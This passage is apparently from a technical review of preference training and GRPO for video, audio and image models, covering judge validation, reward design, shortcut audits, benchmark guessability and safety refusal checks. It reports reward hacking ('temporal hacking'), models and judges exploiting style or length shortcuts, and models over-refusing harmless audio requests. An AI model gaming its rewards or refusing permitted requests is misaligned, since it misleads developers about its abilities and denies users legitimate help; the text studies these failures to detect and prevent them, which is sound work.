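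$$
(p_A,\,p_{\text{tie}},\,p_B) = \text{softmax}\left(\boldsymbol{\alpha} + \boldsymbol{\beta}\,\frac{\Delta-\mu}{s}\right)
$$

Here μ and *s* are the average gap and its standard deviation, and softmax turns three numbers into probabilities that sum to one. With invented constants **α** = (0, 0.5, 0) and **β** = (1, 0, −1), an average gap gives 27% for A, 45% for a tie and 27% for B. A gap two standard deviations in A's favour gives 81%, 18% and 1%. No measurement predicted the verdicts on audio defects, so that category got no hint.

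Gemini-3.1-Pro then labelled more than 10,000 new comparisons, using the audio and these probabilities as hints. On the test set, the hints raised its score on the five separate verdicts from 42.3 to 48.5 out of 100. They also made it declare ties more often, but in every category it still did so much less often than people did. Its accuracy in picking the overall winner didn't measurably change. Park and colleagues found that a related Gemini model often copied wrong emotion labels, so a useful test would be to give Gemini-3.1-Pro deliberately wrong hints and see whether it checks them against the audio.

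The 7B judge picked the listeners' overall winner 69.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on these labels. Adding reinforcement learning and distillation from another model raised this to 73.9%. A randomly chosen listener agreed with the majority 85.8% of the time, though this slightly overstates agreement because the listener's own vote counts towards the majority. The trained judge was right on 85.9% of comparisons where listeners largely agreed but only 56.9% where they were split. It can therefore give a developer useful labels for clear differences but is little help with subtle ones.

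The task's design rules out some shortcuts. Both candidates say the same words, so the judge can't prefer the wordier one or find the winner in the transcript. In single training runs, a version without transcripts scored 74.1%, compared with 70.7% for the version with them. The researchers also randomised the candidates' positions in the training data. But they ran both orders only on an outside Spanish dubbing test, and combined the results without reporting how often the verdict changed. They report no test in which they changed the loudness or replaced the audio with silence. The judge also doesn't decide whether a reply suits a user's tone, so its results aren't evidence of how well it would do that.

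A judge model's explanations also need to be checked separately from its verdicts. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the verdicts, but listeners found the explanations better supported by the audio after training in 11 of 28 comparisons and less well supported in one. Another version of the judge wrote longer explanations that people liked even when its verdicts were wrong. These results are rough, because raters who saw the same comparison twice gave the same overall preference only 27% of the time.

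### Tests before accepting a judge

As with judges of video, a developer needs a few hundred human-labelled pairs from the model being trained. The following tests then show whether the judge is using the right evidence:

1. Run every pair in both orders, with the exact prompt and audio format planned for training. Record how often the judge changes its choice of clip, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs. A few pairs of identical clips will show which position it favours.
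2. Replace the audio with silence of the same length, keeping any transcript. If accuracy hardly falls, either the judge isn't listening or the pairs don't require it. (Silence is safer than sending no audio, since GPT-Audio rejects text-only requests.)
3. For tone, play the same words in two different voices with the same two replies, one recording at a time. Count a sentence as correct only if the judge picks the right reply for both. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the same reply would score zero.
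4. For sound quality, trim silence from the ends, match the loudness and use recordings of the same words. Then make one copy of a clip 6 decibels louder, and separately compare shorter and longer sentences with the same meaning. Differences in length need a human comparison, because extra words can affect how natural a sentence sounds.
5. If the prompt includes an emotion label, a reference answer or measurements, replace some with wrong values and count how often the judge follows them.

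The judge, results and limits in the scorecard below are all invented. Real limits should depend on how much error the training can tolerate.

| Test | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the reply suit the voice?** | | | |
| Agreement with people on ordinary pairs | 72% | At least 70% | Pass |
| Same pairs with silence instead of audio | 69% | At most 55% | Fail |
| Same words in two voices, both choices right | 34% | At least 60% | Fail |
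| Wrong emotion label followed | 58% | At most 15% | Fail |
| **How does the reply sound?** | | | |
| Agreement with people, same words and loudness | 76% | At least 70% | Pass |
| Same clip chosen in both orders | 84% | At least 80% | Pass |
| Preference for a copy 6 decibels louder | 59% | 45% to 55% | Fail |
| Preference for a longer sentence with the same meaning | 68% (people: 55%) | Within 5 points of people | Fail |

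The invented judge agrees with people on 72% of ordinary pairs about tone, but it does almost as well without the audio, so a developer should reject it for that job. It could still compare recordings of the same words once software has matched their loudness, which prevents both biases found in the sound tests. The developer would run each pair in both orders and drop the 16% on which the judge's choice changes. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the 72% and 76% agreement scores don't show that the judge is better at one job than the other.

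## Training against answers that can be checked

Some questions have an answer that a program can check, so training on them doesn't need a judge. If a clip shows a woman pouring milk into a cup and then adding tea, a program can mark a response to "Which goes in first?" by comparing one word with the known answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers the same question several times, a rule scores each response, and training makes the better ones more likely. Because the responses come from the current version of the model, they contain its current mistakes, whereas fixed preference pairs can go out of date.

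### How GRPO compares responses

GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. If *G* responses to one question have rewards *r₁* to *r_G*, the advantage of response *i* is

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers eight times and each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0. With six right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43 = 0.58 and a wrong one −0.75 / 0.43 = −1.73.

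| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. Training then maximises

$$
\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}
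$$

Here ρ_i is the response's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. With ε at 0.2, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't improve the objective any further until the model samples new responses. The last term penalises drift from the reference model.

When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *STRIVE* (2026) and *FrameGRPO* (2026) address this by varying the video within a group, so that the responses are more likely to differ. *FrameGRPO* gives some responses fewer frames. A correct response with fewer frames gets extra credit if every response with the full set is wrong. The removed frames may have been a distraction, but with multiple-choice questions the response may also be a lucky guess. The method also does little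 for questions that the model can answer from a few isolated frames, because changing the number of frames barely changes the responses.

### Right answers that don't depend on the clip

A rule that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to "The cup holds white liquid before she lifts the teapot, so milk" and "Many people pour the milk first, so milk." Both responses get the same advantage, and training makes the guess more likely along with the observation.

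Questions that can be answered without seeing the image or video are common. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on the 263,000 image and video questions that Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025) had collected for *Video-R1*, an early video model trained with GRPO. Given only the question and any answer options, GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% correctly. In one example, the question was where a person was pouring cooking oil, and the wok was more plausible than wrong options such as the sink and the floor. Zhang and colleagues removed every question GPT-5-mini answered correctly, though some may have been lucky guesses, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the rest. This improved performance by up to 6.2 points compared with training on the full set.

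Under GRPO, the most harmful of these questions are the ones the model guesses right only some of the time, because training then reinforces whatever reasoning led to the correct guesses. If the model guesses right every time, the group gives no signal and the question only wastes computation.

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports improvements after training even when the model received no frames. Possible causes include better guessing and better answer formatting.

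### Rewarding the right image

A model given several images can answer correctly while looking at the wrong image. If the question is whether there is a cup on the table in Image 2, and there is, a model that looks at the cup in Image 4 instead may also answer "yes".

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MIRG-RL*, reduce this problem by making the image number part of the answer. Their model has to find an object among several pictures, give the number of the picture and draw a box around the object. The reward has three parts:

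- 1 for following the required format
- 1 for naming the right image
- the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, from 0 to 1

The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, known as intersection over union (IoU). As written, the overlap term compares only coordinates, so a box in the wrong image can score well if its position is right. With an overlap of 0.7, a response scores 2.7 if it names the right image and 1.7 if it doesn't.

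Qwen2-VL-7B was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples, then with GRPO on 7,000 questions that had only final answers. The test counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is above 0.5.

| Training of Qwen2-VL-7B | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| GRPO only | 35.9% |
| Supervised, answers only | 51.0% |
| Supervised, answers only, then GRPO | 55.6% |
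| Supervised, with reasoning, image numbers and boxes | 60.6% |
| The same, then GRPO | 64.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. GRPO alone did poorly, probably because a model that rarely finds the object has few good responses to reinforce. Adding the whole GRPO stage to one of the supervised models produced a gain of 4.31 points. Zheng and colleagues credit this gain to the image reward, but they didn't compare GRPO with and without that reward, so its own contribution is unknown.

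### Ordered against shuffled frames

Feng and colleagues designed a reward to make the model use the order of events. For each video question, the model generates eight responses from the frames in order and four from the same frames shuffled. If the share of right answers is at least as high with the ordered frames as with the shuffled ones, every right answer from the ordered group gets a bonus of 0.3.

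The rule also gives the bonus when the two shares are equal. For a question such as "What colour is the cup?", the model may answer correctly every time with both versions and still receive the bonus for using time. The paper's text describes the ordered share as having to be higher, but its formula includes ties. The later *Reasoning as Intersection* (2026) uses the same rule, including ties, and also rewards agreement with frames likely to contain the evidence.

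A second problem is that GRPO gives all the right answers in a group the same bonus, then cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation. With six of eight right, rewards of 1.3 and 0 give advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, exactly as rewards of 1 and 0 do. The bonus changes the advantages only if the responses also differ in another reward. *Video-R1* adds such a reward, an extra 0.2 for right answers between 320 and 512 tokens long. If three of the six right answers are in that range, the order bonus lowers their advantage from 0.77 to 0.73 and raises that of the other three from 0.36 to 0.41. This slightly weakens the preference for length but does nothing to encourage reasoning about time. The shuffled responses can't make up for this. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they only decide the bonus and that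 the model never trains on them directly.

Even so, Feng and colleagues report better results with the bonus. These are accuracies in percent with 16 frames.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TempCompass | Video-MME | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning | 69.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| Then plain GRPO | 71.3 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| Then GRPO with the order bonus (Video-R1) | 72.6 | 57.4 | 56.9 |
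| As Video-R1, but without image questions | 69.8 | 53.8 | 53.9 |

The bonus version beat plain GRPO on all six tests, by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Questions with partial credit might explain some of this gain, since their rewards vary within a group. Chance might also explain some of it, since the scores have no error bars, as might any mismatch between the software and the published formula. The score on TempCompass, which tests perception of time, was only 0.4 points higher than the untrained model's. Leaving out the image questions lowered scores more than leaving out the bonus did.

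Feng and colleagues also used a larger model to check for temporal reasoning in responses to questions that required it. It found such reasoning in 75.0% of responses from the model trained with the bonus and 60.2% of responses from the model trained without it. But a model can describe a sequence of events without having used the order of the frames.

When Zhang and colleagues retested Video-R1 with 16 frames, it averaged 52.0% on three tests that Feng and colleagues had also used, while the untrained model averaged 54.6%. Feng and colleagues had found Video-R1 ahead on all three. On one of these tests, MMVU, Video-R1 scored 54.5% in one study and 64.2% in the other. Such a large difference for the same model suggests that prompting or scoring matters more than the order bonus.

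### Subtracting the shuffled score

*Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses shuffled frames in a way that avoids both problems. Its method, TGPO, generates one response from the shuffled frames and subtracts that response's reward from the reward of every response to the ordered frames. It then computes the mean and standard deviation over all the questions in a training batch instead of within each group, where the subtraction would cancel just as the bonus does.

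Suppose a batch contains two questions about the tea clip, one about order and one about the cup's colour. The model answers each question correctly in six of eight attempts. With shuffled frames, it gets the order question wrong and the colour question right.

| Response | Reward | Minus the shuffled reward | Advantage over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, right | 1 | 1 | +1.13 |
| Order, wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
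| Colour, right | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Colour, wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.89 |

Training now concentrates on the order question. It also makes right answers about colour slightly less likely and wrong ones much less likely. A developer who also cares about colour would need to check whether the model's answers about it have got worse.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with both methods on the same data, which consisted of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about first-person video.

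| Test | Plain GRPO | TGPO |
|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 46.5% | 49.6% |
| EgoPlan | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| EgoPlan 2 | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| VLM4D | 46.8% | 49.6% |
| EgoTempo | 40.0% | 45.2% |

This is better evidence for an order reward than Video-R1's, because the mechanism can work as described. But the comparison changes the reward and the normalisation together, so either could have caused the gains. All five tests emphasise time or planning, so they wouldn't reveal a loss on questions about colour. The method also takes less compute than Video-R1's, because it generates one extra response per question instead of four.

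As with input pairs, a model can sometimes still work out the answer after the frames are shuffled, since a single frame of the cup with only milk in it shows that the milk went in first. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* therefore suggests, but doesn't test, rewarding the use of order only on questions whose answer changes when the events are reordered, such as which of two cups someone taps first.

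### Rewarding the right moment

If the training data includes the time of an event, a rule can check when the model says it happened. The usual reward is again intersection over union, computed here on time intervals. If the woman pours the milk from 10 to 16 seconds and the model says 12 to 18, the two intervals share 4 seconds and together cover 8, so the reward is 0.5.

*TimeThink* (2026) applies this to each step of the model's reasoning as well as to the answer. Suppose she pours the tea from 30 to 36 seconds, and one step of the reasoning correctly places the milk at 10 to 16. Averaging that step's overlap with both events would give it only 0.5. In a trial of the average, the model wrote very long steps to cover everything. *TimeThink* therefore compares each step with the event it matches best, which gives this step 1. Adding the step reward improved results by 5.0% over plain GRPO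 on Charades-STA, a test of finding a described moment in a video. On its own, the best match doesn't stop a model from earning the reward several times by citing the same event at every step.

*VisionCoach* (2026) adds a reward for drawing boxes around the right objects, but counts a box only if the time the model gives is accurate enough. Otherwise the model could name the wrong moment and still be rewarded for boxing a cup that sits on the table throughout the clip. For a similar reason, *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) rewards a model for citing informative frames only when its answer is right and in the required format.

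These rewards check what the model writes about time, whereas *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) tries to check whether the reasoning depends on the frames. After the model writes its reasoning, the software shuffles only the frames near the true start and end of the event and measures how much less likely the same reasoning becomes. A large drop earns a reward if the predicted interval is accurate enough. Each response has its own drop, so GRPO's formula doesn't cancel this reward the way it cancels Video-R1's bonus. The reward can still fail if neighbouring frames look so alike that shuffling them changes little.

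The same rules also work for some questions about sound. A program can compare the predicted and true times of a dog's bark, or count the wrong words in a transcript, much as *Video-R1* does for printed text in images. A sympathetic reply to a sarcastic remark has no single correct wording, so the ParaS2S project used GRPO with a learned reward model. A rule could check the model's answer to "Is the speaker sarcastic?", but a model can recognise sarcasm and still reply badly.

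### Longer reasoning and the image

GRPO often trains a model to write out its reasoning before the answer, and *Video-R1* rewards it for keeping that reasoning fairly long. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning can make models that take a single image less accurate. They interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy at first rose with more reasoning, but on two tests with demanding images it then fell more than 2% from its peak.

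GPT-5 attributed 55.2% of Vision-R1's wrong responses to misreading the image and 33.1% to errors of logic. In most of the cases where it misread the image, the model gave the right answer when stopped at some earlier point in its reasoning. Some of those earlier answers were probably right by luck, because the model had many chances to answer. But its attention to the image also faded as the reasoning grew longer, and showing it the image again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning.

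VAPO, a training method from Tian and colleagues, adds a reward for continuing to perceive the image correctly. At several points in its reasoning, the model judges whether short statements about the image, such as "the cup is white", are true or false. Tian and colleagues report average gains of 2% to 4% over strong existing models. For video, the statements could cover events as well as objects, but someone would have to check them against the frames the model receives.

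### Temporal hacking

*Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) uses the term "temporal hacking" for a form of reward hacking in which a model satisfies its training signal from a few frames and misses the rest of the video.

To find training examples that allow it, the researchers measured how well a model predicts a caption from the whole video and from one randomly chosen frame. Their temporal perplexity score is

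$$
T = \text{loss}(\text{caption} \mid \text{one frame}) - \text{loss}(\text{caption} \mid \text{all frames})
$$

where the loss is the average negative log-probability per token. For the caption "a woman makes tea", the losses might be 1.5 and 1.4, so the score is 0.1 and one frame is nearly enough. For "she pours the milk, then the tea, then taps the cup", they might be 2.2 and 1.4, for a score of 0.8.

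Models trained on captions with higher scores did better on video tests and spread their attention over more frames. When the scores were low, adding more data didn't help. This is reasonable evidence that models learn little about time from captions that need only one frame, though high-scoring captions are also more detailed, and the extra detail could help for other reasons.

The remedy changes the training data by using software to detect the people and objects in each frame, record their position, appearance and actions, and link them across the video. The model gets part of this information from a few random frames and has to supply the rest, for example by tracing a cup's position through the whole clip. The table compares this with adding the same amount of ordinary video data.

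| Added training data | MVBench | TGIF-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| Ordinary video data | 57.7 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| Tracking data | 58.8 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

The tracking data did better on all three tests, but it beat ordinary data by only about one point on MVBench. On Video-MME, the model scored 53.4% without the tracking data and 52.6% with it. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of frames from 8 to 32 changed scores by half a point or less. The extra frames would probably have helped more if the model had learned to use the whole video.

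The paper describes this in reinforcement learning terms, but the experiments use ordinary next-token training on fixed text, and the "reward" is how well the model predicts that text. The experiments don't sample or compare several responses, so the results don't measure how often GRPO causes the same behaviour. GRPO may be more prone to it, since a one-word answer is easier to reach from a single frame than a detailed caption. A developer could adapt the score by comparing how often the model is right with one frame and with all of them, then dropping questions where the two rates are about the same.

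### GRPO and DPO on the same data

Shukla and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B with GRPO on their multi-image data. They used three rewards: one for responses close to 20 tokens long, one for the required format and one for similarity to the correct answer. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-2B | Column labelled Mantis-Eval | Column labelled BLINK | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
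| None | 47.0 | 79.6 | 49.7 |
| DPO | 53.9 | 81.7 | 50.6 |
| GRPO | 61.3 | 70.6 | 61.7 |

GRPO gained more than DPO on two tests but lost nine points on the other. The first two test labels seem to be swapped, so the loss was probably on Mantis-Eval and one of the large gains was probably on BLINK. The difference is clearest on NLVR2, where DPO left the model at chance and GRPO raised its score by 12 points.

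Shukla and colleagues attribute the loss to GRPO's sensitivity to the choice of rewards and settings, but they didn't test this. The two methods also differed in more than their training objective, since GRPO ignored the rejected responses and had rewards for length and format that DPO lacked. A closer comparison would sample responses from the model, pair the right ones with the wrong ones for DPO, and use the same samples and the same rule for GRPO.

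GRPO doesn't always beat supervised fine-tuning either. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* trained Qwen3-VL-8B three times with each method and tested it on CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of moving and colliding objects. With the frames in order, the GRPO models were 3.9 points less accurate than the supervised ones (interval 0.5 to 7.4). When the frames were shuffled, the GRPO models' accuracy fell by 2.8 points less, which suggests that they relied less on order, but the interval for this difference includes zero. The study covers only one model on artificial videos, but it is more careful than most comparisons because it repeats the training runs and reports error estimates.

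GRPO also takes more compute per question than DPO. The model has to write eight responses, often several hundred tokens each, before it can learn from any of them, while DPO can reuse stored pairs. The extra compute is easier to justify when the answers are easy to check and the model already gets some of them right. If the model almost never answers correctly, supervised fine-tuning has to come first, as it did in *MIRG-RL*.

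Developers can use both methods in one model. Qwen3.5-Omni's developers, for example, use reinforcement learning for its text and DPO for its speech. A program can check a date or a count in a written answer, but it can't check whether a voice sounds natural in the same way, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

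## Checking the pairs before training and the model after it

A judge can pick the response that people preferred without checking either response against the input. Suppose people watch a clip of a woman laughing nervously and choose between two descriptions of her feelings, each written by a different model. If one model's descriptions usually win, a judge can score well just by recognising that model's style.

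In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this shortcut in EmoPrefer, a collection of human preferences between descriptions of emotion in video. A probe that received only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them scored 65.8 out of 100. A fine-tuned 7B judge that received the text of the descriptions, 12 frames and the sound scored 66.8.

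### Why the probe did so well

The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

$$
P(\text{first description preferred}) = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{18}x_{18})
$$

Four of the 18 numbers describe length, and the other 14 record which of seven models wrote each description. Yang and colleagues trained every predictor on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, leaving out ties. The scores are weighted F1, which is similar to accuracy. When they shuffled the writers' names, the writer-only probe fell to 47.3, roughly the score of a predictor with no useful information.

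| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Similar lengths (310) | Label contradicts the writers' win rates (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Writer only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and writer | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text, 12 frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

The two judges didn't receive the writers' names, but they could infer them from style. A simple classifier based on word counts identified the writer of a description 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Every pair contains descriptions by two writers, so this clue is always available. The writers' win rates range from 32% to 79%, and always choosing the description by the writer with the higher rate matches the human label on 66% of pairs.

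Matching the lengths of the descriptions barely weakened the shortcut and revealed no benefit from the video. Of the 310 pairs with similar lengths, there were 38 where the text judge was right and the judge with frames and sound was not, and 37 where the reverse was true. With so few pairs, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

The last column covers pairs in which people preferred the writer with the lower win rate. The text judge picked the usual winner on 80% of these pairs, and the judge with frames and sound did so on 73%. Random guessing would give 50%. The video may have made the judge rely slightly less on style, but that didn't improve its overall score.

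The audit shows that a score of about 66 on EmoPrefer isn't evidence that a judge used the video, but Yang and colleagues don't conclude that people ignored it. One writer may win more often because it describes emotions more accurately, which would make its style a fair clue to quality. They also tried to remove the influence of length and win rate from a text judge's scores. This left the judge near chance, at 50.5, but it could also have removed real differences in quality. Stronger judges might find evidence that these 7B models missed.

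Agreement between annotators doesn't prevent length from predicting which description is preferred. An earlier version of EmoPrefer kept only pairs on which three people agreed, and a probe given only the descriptions' lengths scored 79.7 on it. Only one of its pairs had descriptions of similar length.

### Checking a set of pairs

The same kind of probe can test any set of preference pairs before training. A model that learns only a shortcut that is right on 66% of pairs can lower the average DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.64, by the same calculation as for a judge's random errors. Most of the loss then remains for the model to reduce by other means. If the shortcut is right on 95% of pairs, the loss can fall to 0.20, and the model can learn most of the preferences without using the input.

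A developer should put the two responses in random order and train the probe, a classifier, on their wording and length. The probe should leave out their source in the many sets where the chosen response is an original caption and the rejected one is an edited copy, because the source would give away the answer every time. A language model that receives the question and both responses, but not the video, can find subtler clues, such as an implausible rejected answer. All pairs about the same video should go together in either the training or the test data, or the probe may memorise them. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so 52% accuracy is consistent with guessing, but 60% is cause for concern.

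If knowing which writer produced a response helps predict the label, the developer can drop pairs until any two writers beat each other equally often. Suppose writer A beats writer B in 70 of 100 pairs. The developer can keep all 30 of B's wins and a random 30 of A's, which discards 40 pairs. Sampling both responses from the same model avoids the problem without discarding any.

The developer should also compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses within each type of question. Zhang and colleagues report that chosen responses in VideoRewardBench average 102.9 words and rejected ones 104.6, but an overall average can hide opposite patterns, for example if longer descriptions and shorter refusals tend to win. For most question types, Zhang and colleagues also dropped the questions that a strong model answered correctly without the video.

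Pairs that contradict the shortcut should go into a separate test set, because a judge or model that follows the shortcut will score below chance on them. These pairs also contain more labelling errors than the rest. Suppose writer A's description is better in 80% of pairs and annotators make random mistakes in 10%. Writer B then wins 26% of the labels (18% correctly and 8% by mistake), so 31% of B's wins are wrong. Balancing the two writers' wins therefore raises the error rate in the training data.

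People should therefore recheck a sample of the labels against the video, starting with the pairs that contradict the shortcut. Such checks can find many errors even in widely used data. For *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) had people relabel LVBench, a benchmark of hour-long videos used to evaluate LongVPO, and corrected 20.5% of its answers.

### How much models can answer without the input

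The tests used after training have shortcuts too. Piercy and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and answer options from six video tests, with and without the videos. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Test | Guessing | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 |
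| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 |

The model kept about half its accuracy without the video, but some of that is luck. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing rate from both scores:

$$
\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy without input} - \text{guessing rate}}{\text{accuracy with input} - \text{guessing rate}}
$$

On this measure, the model kept 29% on average, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema.

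*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video tests. On 35 of them, a method that used no frames came within five percentage points of a model's accuracy with the full video. Some of the 35 met this condition only because the model did badly even with the video. The condition held for 19% of tests released up to 2024 and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that newer tests are easier to guess because language models help write the questions.

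They also shuffled the frames on 51 tests, and models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. A small drop after shuffling is therefore normal on most video tests and is weak evidence of whether a model can follow events. Testing that ability requires questions whose answers depend on the order of the frames.

Better language models can also answer more of an old test's questions without the video. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 47.0% of Video-MME's questions correctly this way and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 58.2%. The most extreme case is *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a test about caring for people with dementia. Four leading models scored between 82% and 85% on it without any frames, and adding frames raised none of their scores by more than 0.3 points. Questions about whether the caregiver in the clip responded appropriately were an exception,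 and one of the four models scored 50% on these without the video, which is chance level.

Audio tests have the same weakness. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, report that eight models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy on three audio tests without the sound. Subtracting the guessing rate reduces this to 45% on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) found that text-only models beat one older audio model, Qwen-Audio-Chat, on MMAU and MMAR.

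Training on audio can make a model better at guessing answers without the audio. Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 60.9% on MMAU without sound, while its base text model scored 45.5%. If a developer had measured only accuracy with sound, this 15-point gain would have looked like better audio understanding.

Test writers can make questions hard to guess. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for first-person video, a small text-only model scored 23.8% with four options, though a larger one might do better. Without sound, models also lost a substantial part of their accuracy on *MedMosaic* (2026), a test of medical audio. Removing the options also makes guessing harder. In *Moment-Video* (2026), which covers very brief events, six models answered only 1% to 11% of open-ended questions correctly without the video. But open-ended answers need a judge, and Piercy and colleagues found that changing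 the judge could change the measured accuracy of the same answers by up to 11.9 points.

### Checks after training

Because tests differ so much, a developer needs to compare the model with its earlier version, scoring each with and without the images, video or audio. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of questions about traffic videos, calls the difference between a model's two scores the visual gain. If training raises accuracy but not the visual gain, the model has probably become better at guessing.

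| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the input | Accuracy rises as much as it does with the input | The model guesses better |
| Swap in a clip with a different answer | The model keeps its old answer | It ignores the input |
| Reorder the events and change the answer to match | Accuracy is much lower than in the original order | It relies on the usual order of events |
| Mute the sound | The model still describes a sound | It guesses the sound from the picture |
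| Test single images and text | Accuracy falls | Training has damaged earlier skills |
| Count words and correct details | Both fall | The model makes fewer errors by saying less |
| Ask about things that are present | More wrong "no" answers | It denies too much |
| Ask answerable questions and make harmless requests | More refusals | It is too cautious |

For the first check, the prompt should require a choice. Otherwise, a model trained to admit that it can't tell may decline to answer, and its low score would understate how well it can guess. A second run without that requirement shows how often the model admits that the evidence is missing.

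It's best to remove the input completely. A black video worked nearly as well for Gemini 3.6 Flash, with scores within about four points of those without video. Foo and colleagues warn that silence can change an audio model's answers by itself, so it's a poor substitute for no audio. If the software requires an audio file, the developer should use the same silent file before and after training.

A change in answer format can also look like a change in ability. When Gemini answered QBench-Video's questions without the video, the official scoring program gave it 17.3%, but a more flexible program gave the same answers 50.8%. Most of the difference came from answers that put the letter in brackets. Preference training often changes how a model writes, so a developer should read a sample of the answers that the program marked wrong.

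*Watch Before You Answer* included some of these checks. On questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from the text alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.9% with 16 frames before training. GRPO on the full dataset lowered this to 41.7%, while GRPO on only the training questions of this kind raised it to 45.2%. The model trained on only those questions also improved on MMMU, which tests college-level questions about images, from 56.7% to 58.7%.

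### Refusals in video and speech

Preferences about harmful requests need separate checks, because a refusal learned from text may not carry over to video. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) found that models gave more unsafe answers when the harm was in the video rather than in the words of the request. Using more frames could also increase unsafe answers. For openly harmful requests, LLaVA-Video-72B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 52% with one frame to 72% with 64.

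Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, measured refusals in six open models. On average, the models refused 53% of the time when the request itself was openly harmful and 14% when only the video was. Some of the extra answers they gave in the second case were safe, so the rate of unsafe answers rose less, from 36% to 48%. The models labelled the video content with an average accuracy of 91%, so failure to recognise it doesn't explain the rise. Telling them to look for harm in the video before deciding lowered the unsafe rate to 0.8%. A model that refused everything would have an unsafe rate of zero, so this result needs a matching test on harmless requests.

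Safety training on video can also improve refusals in text. In *SafeVid* (2025), training on preferences about harmful requests that accompany videos raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's safety rate on a text-only test from 74.7% to 94.0%. *SafeVid* reports little loss of general video skill.

Preference training can weaken refusals even when it doesn't target safety. VITA-Audio, for example, refused fewer harmful requests after DPO on the text of its spoken answers. Developers should therefore run these checks after any preference training.

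Models can also refuse too much. A shout of "take him out!" might sound like a threat on its own but not over the noise of a football match. Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *AOR-Bench*, tested 12 audio models on speech that sounds harmful alone but is harmless with its background sound. The models refused between 18% and 66% of these requests. To balance this against refusals of the same speech without the background, which counts as harmful, the benchmark uses the score

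$$
S = \frac{2T(1-O)}{T + (1-O)}
$$

where *T* is the share of harmful requests refused and *O* the share of harmless ones refused. Qwen2-Audio and MiMo-Audio both refused about 18% of the harmless requests, but their scores of 83 and 55 out of 100 imply that they refused about 83% and 41% of the harmful ones. Measuring only excess caution would have made them look equally good.

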